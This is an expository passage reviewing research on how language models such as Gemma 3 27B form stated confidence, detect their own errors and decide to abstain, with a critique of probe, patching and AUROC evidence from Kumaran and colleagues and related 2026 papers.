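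A language model still has the question in its input when it rates its answer, whereas a viewer in the dots task cannot watch the same dots again. The model could therefore find a mistake just by processing the question a second time.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers before it predicts the next token. Gemma 3 27B, the open Google model in most of these experiments, has 62 layers. After each layer, every token has an activation, a list of numbers (5,376 in this model) that later layers can use when processing that token and the ones after it. A linear probe is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights that researchers fit to predict something, such as whether an answer is right. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change an activation and check whether the output changes.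 In patching, they replace an activation with one copied from another run of the model.

Many of the results are AUROCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A confidence signal's AUROC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC can also measure how well a signal predicts any other yes/no outcome.

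### How a stated confidence forms

Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma answer general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset. They then showed it each question and answer in a new prompt and asked it to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Gemma got 77.4% of the questions right, and its ratings separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71.

Researchers wanted to know whether Gemma works out its confidence when the prompt asks for it or beforehand. They could check the line break just after the answer, which comes before the request for a rating. A token can't use anything that comes after it, so any confidence stored at the line break must have formed without the request.

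Researchers averaged Gemma's activations over the 25 correct answers with the highest confidence ratings and over the 25 with the lowest, then subtracted the second average from the first. Adding a small multiple of this difference at the line break raised Gemma's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it. The effect there was strongest in layers 21 to 25, and the same change one token later had no effect. At the last token of the prompt, where Gemma produces the rating, the effect was strongest in layers 30 to 35.

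In another experiment, they replaced the activation at the line break with one from a different question. An activation from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, and one from a high-confidence question raised the rating of a low-confidence answer, although the prompt text had not changed. Swaps between trials with similar confidence did not shift ratings this way, so the activation carries information about confidence and not just about the content of the answer.

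They also cut the connections between particular tokens. Cutting the direct connections from the question and answer to the last token changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control cut did. With a short prompt, cutting the connection from the line break to the last token changed about 21%, so the rating seems to come from a summary that forms at the line break. With the longer prompt, this cut had no effect, probably because the information could travel through the hundred or more tokens in between.

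If stated confidence were a readout of the log-probabilities, the two would agree closely. The average log-probability explained only 8.4% of the variance in Gemma's ratings. Kumaran and colleagues added five other summaries (the lowest, highest, first and last token's log-probability, and the variance across tokens), and the six together explained 10%. The activation at the line break explained a further 38%. Some of the remaining variance is probably noise, because Gemma's ratings of the same answers under two different prompts correlated at only 0.63.

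They also altered the activation at the colon before the answer, which Gemma uses to predict the answer's first token, and the rating did not change. They take this as evidence that confidence does not come from the process that generates the answer. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the answer was already in the prompt, so Gemma could work out from the text after the colon how well the answer fitted the question.

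The main pattern also appeared in mathematics and multiple-choice questions, in the smaller model Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Magistral Small, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Removing the information at the line break made no difference in Magistral, apparently because the written reasoning also contained it.

Together, these results count strongly against a pure readout of token log-probabilities. The model forms the rating after it has processed the whole answer, and the rating draws on information that the six summaries lack. The results don't show what the model computes at that stage. Kumaran and colleagues describe it as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, and leave open whether it is introspection in any stronger sense.

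### Gemma checks its own answers

In the error-detection study, Gemma first answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions without explanation and gave each answer a confidence class. In a new prompt, it then saw each question with its answer and judged whether the answer was correct, replying with a single letter, Y or N. Finally, it saw its verdict and gave the answer it now judged correct.

Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Gemma accepted (answered "Y" to) 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. With right answers as the signal and "Y" as the response, d' is 1.67, with a strong bias towards "Y" (c = −1.34). Roughly five in six of the answers Gemma rejected were wrong.

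Kumaran and colleagues tested what predicts the verdict. The figures in the table are AUROCs.

| Predictor of "Y" or "N" | All answers | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Probe at the line break | 0.99 | 0.96 |

They conclude that the advantage of stated confidence over log-probability rules out a first-order account. But the comparison only shows that the model's stated confidence agrees with its own verdict on the same answer. If Gemma overrated every answer that contained a famous name, its ratings and verdicts would match on those answers, and both would be wrong. Stated confidence was no better than average log-probability at predicting whether the answer was right (0.74 against 0.76).

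The probe's score is also less surprising because the probe reads an activation from the same run that produces the verdict, while the stated confidence comes from an earlier prompt. The probe's output correlated at 0.91 with how strongly Gemma favoured "Y" over "N", so the verdict had mostly formed by the line break, before the prompt asked for one. This fits the earlier finding about stated confidence.

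The findings of Kumaran and colleagues replicated unevenly, although they write that all of them replicate. Qwen 2.5 7B accepted only half of its wrong answers, with a d' of 1.63. Across all answers, log-probability predicted its verdicts better than stated confidence did (0.75 against 0.70), but among wrong answers stated confidence predicted them better. On MNLI, a task that asks how two sentences are logically related, Gemma accepted nearly all its answers except "neutral", so Kumaran and colleagues analysed only the "neutral" answers. Among these, its stated confidence barely predicted its verdicts (0.53), and it was more confident in the wrong answers it accepted than in the right ones.

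### Which errors it can fix

Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers in the last step, and about a third of the new answers were right. Neither its stated confidence (0.52) nor the strength of its verdict (0.53) predicted which new answers were right. A probe of the activation at the line break reached 0.61, and similar probes reached 0.68 in Qwen and 0.86 on MNLI. Kumaran and colleagues take this as a sign that the activation encodes whether the model knows enough to correct its error.

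An AUROC of 0.61 is a weak signal, and it may only reflect how much Gemma knows about the topic, since the activation at the line break can depend on the question as well as the answer. To control for this, Kumaran and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question and counted how many were right. The probe still improved predictions of whether the second answer would be right, from 0.915 to 0.934. These scores are much higher than 0.61, probably because this analysis covers all the questions, including the many right answers that Gemma left unchanged.

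They also report that the probe for verdicts and a probe for this measure of knowledge point in almost perpendicular directions in activation space, with a cosine of 0.007. But two random directions in a space with 5,376 dimensions are nearly always almost perpendicular, so the low cosine reveals little. In their own data, a probe trained on MNLI verdicts predicted the trivia verdicts at 0.93, although its cosine with the trivia probe was only 0.13.

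The gain in accuracy may not depend on error detection either. The first prompt forbade reasoning, but the last one did not, and Gemma's responses to it often included some. Of the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, it had just accepted 328 as correct. It fixed some of those too, perhaps because it could now reason about the question.

### Restoring and removing the signal

To test whether the line break matters causally, Kumaran and colleagues used 1,000 questions on which Gemma's d' was 1.17. They replaced the tokens of each answer with an average over other answers, which reduced d' to 0.09. They then restored one original activation at a time. Restoring the last token of the answer in layer 15 raised d' to 1.23. Restoring the line break in layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. Restoring the token after the line break had no effect, even though a probe could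 also predict the verdict from that token.

Removing activations from an otherwise intact run gave a different result. Replacing the line break's activation with an average had almost no effect, but replacing the last answer token's activation lowered d' to −0.21 in layer 22. In layer 27, d' was 0.82 after removing the last answer token alone and 0.31 after removing both that token and the line break. The line break therefore carries enough information for error detection, but Gemma can detect errors without it because the last answer token carries much of the same information. Since that token is also part of the answer, removing it might damage the evaluation or just hide what Gemma is supposed to evaluate.

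### Does stated confidence add information?

Kumaran and colleagues call a system "second-order" if it has an evaluative signal that is partly independent of generation and can disagree with the answer. A post-decisional model also meets this definition. In the stricter sense, a second-order model infers its confidence partly from its own answer and from beliefs about its own reliability, so tests for higher-order self-assessment are more informative.

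One test is whether confidence predicts correct answers better than X_act alone can. Kumaran and colleagues don't report this test, but their results suggest that Gemma would pass it. Stated confidence and average log-probability each have an AUROC of about 0.75, but they correlate at only about 0.23 across the same kind of questions. If both were normally distributed, the best combination of them would have an AUROC of about 0.82.

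This assumes that the average log-probability captures all of X_act, which is doubtful. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) asked five small models multiple-choice questions, then asked each whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "True" as its confidence. He compared this confidence with the average log-probability and the summed log-probability. The table shows the AUROCs for Qwen 2.5 7B.

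| Questions | Average log-probability | Summed log-probability | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (reasoning) | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

The self-check does better than the average on both sets of questions, but worse than the sum on TruthfulQA. The comparison with the sum isn't quite like for like, because the sum sometimes ranks a different answer highest, and Phalod scored it on the answers it ranked highest. Even so, a self-assessment can seem to contain a lot of extra information just because the baseline is poor.

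Kumaran and colleagues argue that under greedy decoding, confidence based on log-probabilities is by definition highest for the chosen answer. This is true of each token but not always of the whole answer. Suppose a question asks for a US president, and the model gives "John" a probability of 0.55 and "Jefferson" 0.45. After "John", it gives "Adams" 0.4, "Tyler" 0.35 and "Kennedy" 0.25. Greedy decoding writes "John Adams", which has a total probability of 0.22, less than half that of "Jefferson". A readout of whole-answer probabilities would correctly prefer "Jefferson", and this would look like error detection. The average log-probability per token would not reveal this, because it is slightly higher for "John Adams" than for "Jefferson". Gemma's answers were typically one to three tokens long, so this can't explain all the apparent error detection, but nobody knows how often it happened.

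An answer's probability can also be split among several wordings. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, dealt with this by sampling 16 answers to each question from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model and grouping them by meaning. The share of samples that agreed with an answer, which is a readout of what the model tends to generate, predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of 0.83. The model's two self-assessments did much worse, with 0.56 for its stated confidence and 0.60 for a yes/no check.

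The controls in the two Kumaran studies don't rule out that Gemma's stated confidence might be a readout of the total probability of all wordings of its answer. All six summaries describe the tokens of only one wording. The 20 sampled answers come closer to testing this, but Kumaran and colleagues counted how many were right, not how many agreed with the answer Gemma gave. To rule it out, an experimenter would have to show that stated confidence adds information beyond agreement between samples.

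### Does Gemma detect errors or doubt its answers?

Answering "N" is not enough to count as error detection, because trivia questions have many possible answers and the model must also favour one of the others. Gemma replaced 97% of the wrong answers it rejected, and about a third of the replacements were right. These replacements corrected more answers than the rejections could have spoiled, since Gemma rejected only about 100 right ones. Gemma's answers therefore improved on average, although the prompt reminded it that it had said "N", which may have pushed it to pick something else.

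Gemma therefore probably passes a modest version of this test, as a viewer would after a second look at the dots. It still has the question, its layers can process the finished answer, which they didn't have before, and in the last step it can reason in writing. Under a post-decisional model, Gemma should be able to detect errors in these conditions without any inference about the decider.

### Answers Gemma did not write

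Confidence is second-order in the strict sense only if the model's own choice counts as evidence. The most relevant data in the error-detection study come from a side experiment with 1,929 questions. For each question, Kumaran and colleagues had GPT-4o invent three wrong answers, and Gemma checked them along with its own. The prompt called every answer "The candidate's answer", so it did not identify Gemma's own.

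| Answer to check | Wrong answers accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 59% | 1.78 |
| Plausible but wrong | 31% | 2.57 |
| Related but clearly wrong | 11% | 3.07 |
| Unrelated | 2% | 5.08 |

Gemma accepted its own mistakes nearly twice as often as another model's plausible ones. The gaps in knowledge that lead Gemma to a wrong answer also mislead it when it checks that answer, which corresponds to a high ρ in the second-order model. A preference for its own work probably doesn't explain the difference, since both sets of answers had the same label.

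Gemma accepted 68% of its wrong answers in the main experiment, where the prompt said "Your answer", compared with 59% in the smaller experiment. Presenting the answers as Gemma's own might have raised the acceptance rate, but the smaller experiment used only a subset of the questions, so the difference could also come from the questions.

Kumaran and colleagues cite more direct evidence from *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs*, a 2026 paper by Kumaran, Fleming and others. It compared models that could see their own first answer with models that could not, and found that choosing an answer can inflate a model's confidence in it and make the model systematically overconfident. This is an action effect, but an accurate self-model would not produce the overconfidence, because inference from correct beliefs about oneself leaves average confidence equal to accuracy.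 Either the model overrates its own reliability, or it favours any answer that its prompt presents as a commitment. The comparison with a randomly picked answer could distinguish these explanations.

In their two studies, Kumaran and colleagues did not tell Gemma that its answers had become less reliable, and they did not make its answers worse while leaving its evaluation of them intact. The first test would best show whether Gemma's confidence comes from a model of itself or from stored habits, and the second whether it is computed separately from the answer or by a shared route.

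They also did not compare Gemma with an outside reader of similar ability. Their nearest control, which predicted the verdicts from word statistics and the lengths of the question and answer, scored only 0.56. That rules out the simplest shortcuts, but a capable reader who has learned which questions Gemma tends to get wrong might still do well, judging by a result from Qwen. When Kumaran and colleagues hid the answer from Qwen in the patching experiment, its d' fell only from 1.44 to 0.83. Qwen kept more than half of its ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, which they attribute to the difficulty of the question, something anyone can judge. Hiding the answer from Gemma removed almost all of this ability, so the two models may judge their answers differently.

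### When stated confidence is uninformative

The error-detection study began with a model whose stated confidence was reasonably informative, but other models' ratings carry very little information. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller relative of the main model, on TriviaQA. The model gave its highest rating on 97.7% of questions but answered only 57.2% of them correctly, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55. Linear probes of its activations reached up to 0.84 on the same questions. The network therefore contained information about correctness that barely affected its ratings.

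Cacioli then tried to train the model to report it. The training examples paired questions with confidence levels based on how many of 10 sampled answers were right. The preregistered version included only questions that the model usually got right, so almost every example had a high confidence level, and the AUROC fell to 0.51. A second version, which was not preregistered, added questions the model usually got wrong, and the AUROC rose to 0.77. A control with shuffled confidence levels stayed at chance.

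The trained model almost always gave a confidence of 5% or 95%, and its accuracy on the trivia questions fell by 7.5 points. So training on a record of successes and failures can produce confidence that tracks correctness. The proposed test with an announced change in reliability is meant to detect this kind of learning.

The 30-billion-parameter model that Matta and colleagues tested also rated nearly everything close to certain, so size alone doesn't solve the problem. Its stated confidence in all the different answers it gave to one question added up to about 6 on average, instead of 1, because it rated several incompatible answers as almost certainly right. Applying the second-order formula would prevent this, because the formula divides a total probability of 1 among the possible answers. Magistral had a similar tendency, with about 92% of its ratings in the top class.

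Matta and colleagues found inconsistencies in the readout as well. A two-step question should be easier when the model is told the result of the first step, but on 31% of such questions, agreement between samples was lower when the model had been given that result. So neither the model's reports nor its generation probabilities behave like the beliefs of an ideal Bayesian observer, and fitting either to Fleming and Daw's equations would have to allow for this.

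### Acting on confidence

A model's behavior could also reveal its self-assessment. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 hard factual questions with four options each. It got 63.7% right. When also allowed to abstain, it did so on 56.6% of questions and got 69.1% of the others right. Its confidence in its original choice, calculated from the probabilities of the options, predicted when it would abstain far better than the difficulty of the question did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when this confidence was about 77%.

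They found similar results in Gemma, in an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model and in DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model. In all four models, stated confidence helped to predict abstention even after they had accounted for the option probabilities, although it was worse than those probabilities at separating right from wrong answers. This suggests that something beyond the option probabilities influences the decision to abstain. As with Gemma's verdicts, though, a bias that affected both stated confidence and abstention would produce the same result.

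GPT-4o also made poor use of its confidence. Its option probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90. If it had answered only the 43% of questions on which this confidence was highest, it would have got more than 90% of them right, assuming normal curves. Instead, its accuracy rose by about five points. This was partly due to the prompt, which included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did.

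To test causation, they changed activations in Gemma and moved its abstention rate from 66.5% to 7.0%. The direction of the change came from contrasting trials in which Gemma strongly preferred its best answer to the abstain option with trials in which it barely did. Pushing activations this way should make answering more likely whether or not the direction represents confidence. In a further analysis, a shift of probability from the abstain option to the answers accounts for about two thirds of the effect. But the probability of the abstain option is nearly the same thing as the outcome, so the analysis can't show that confidence came first.

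In the last part of the study, the prompt told each model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold. With the original wording, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Gemma can follow such a rule, but only with certain wordings. Following the rule would meet Shea and colleagues' criterion for representing reliability, but it doesn't require a second variable, because a model that compared its option probabilities with the threshold would do the same.
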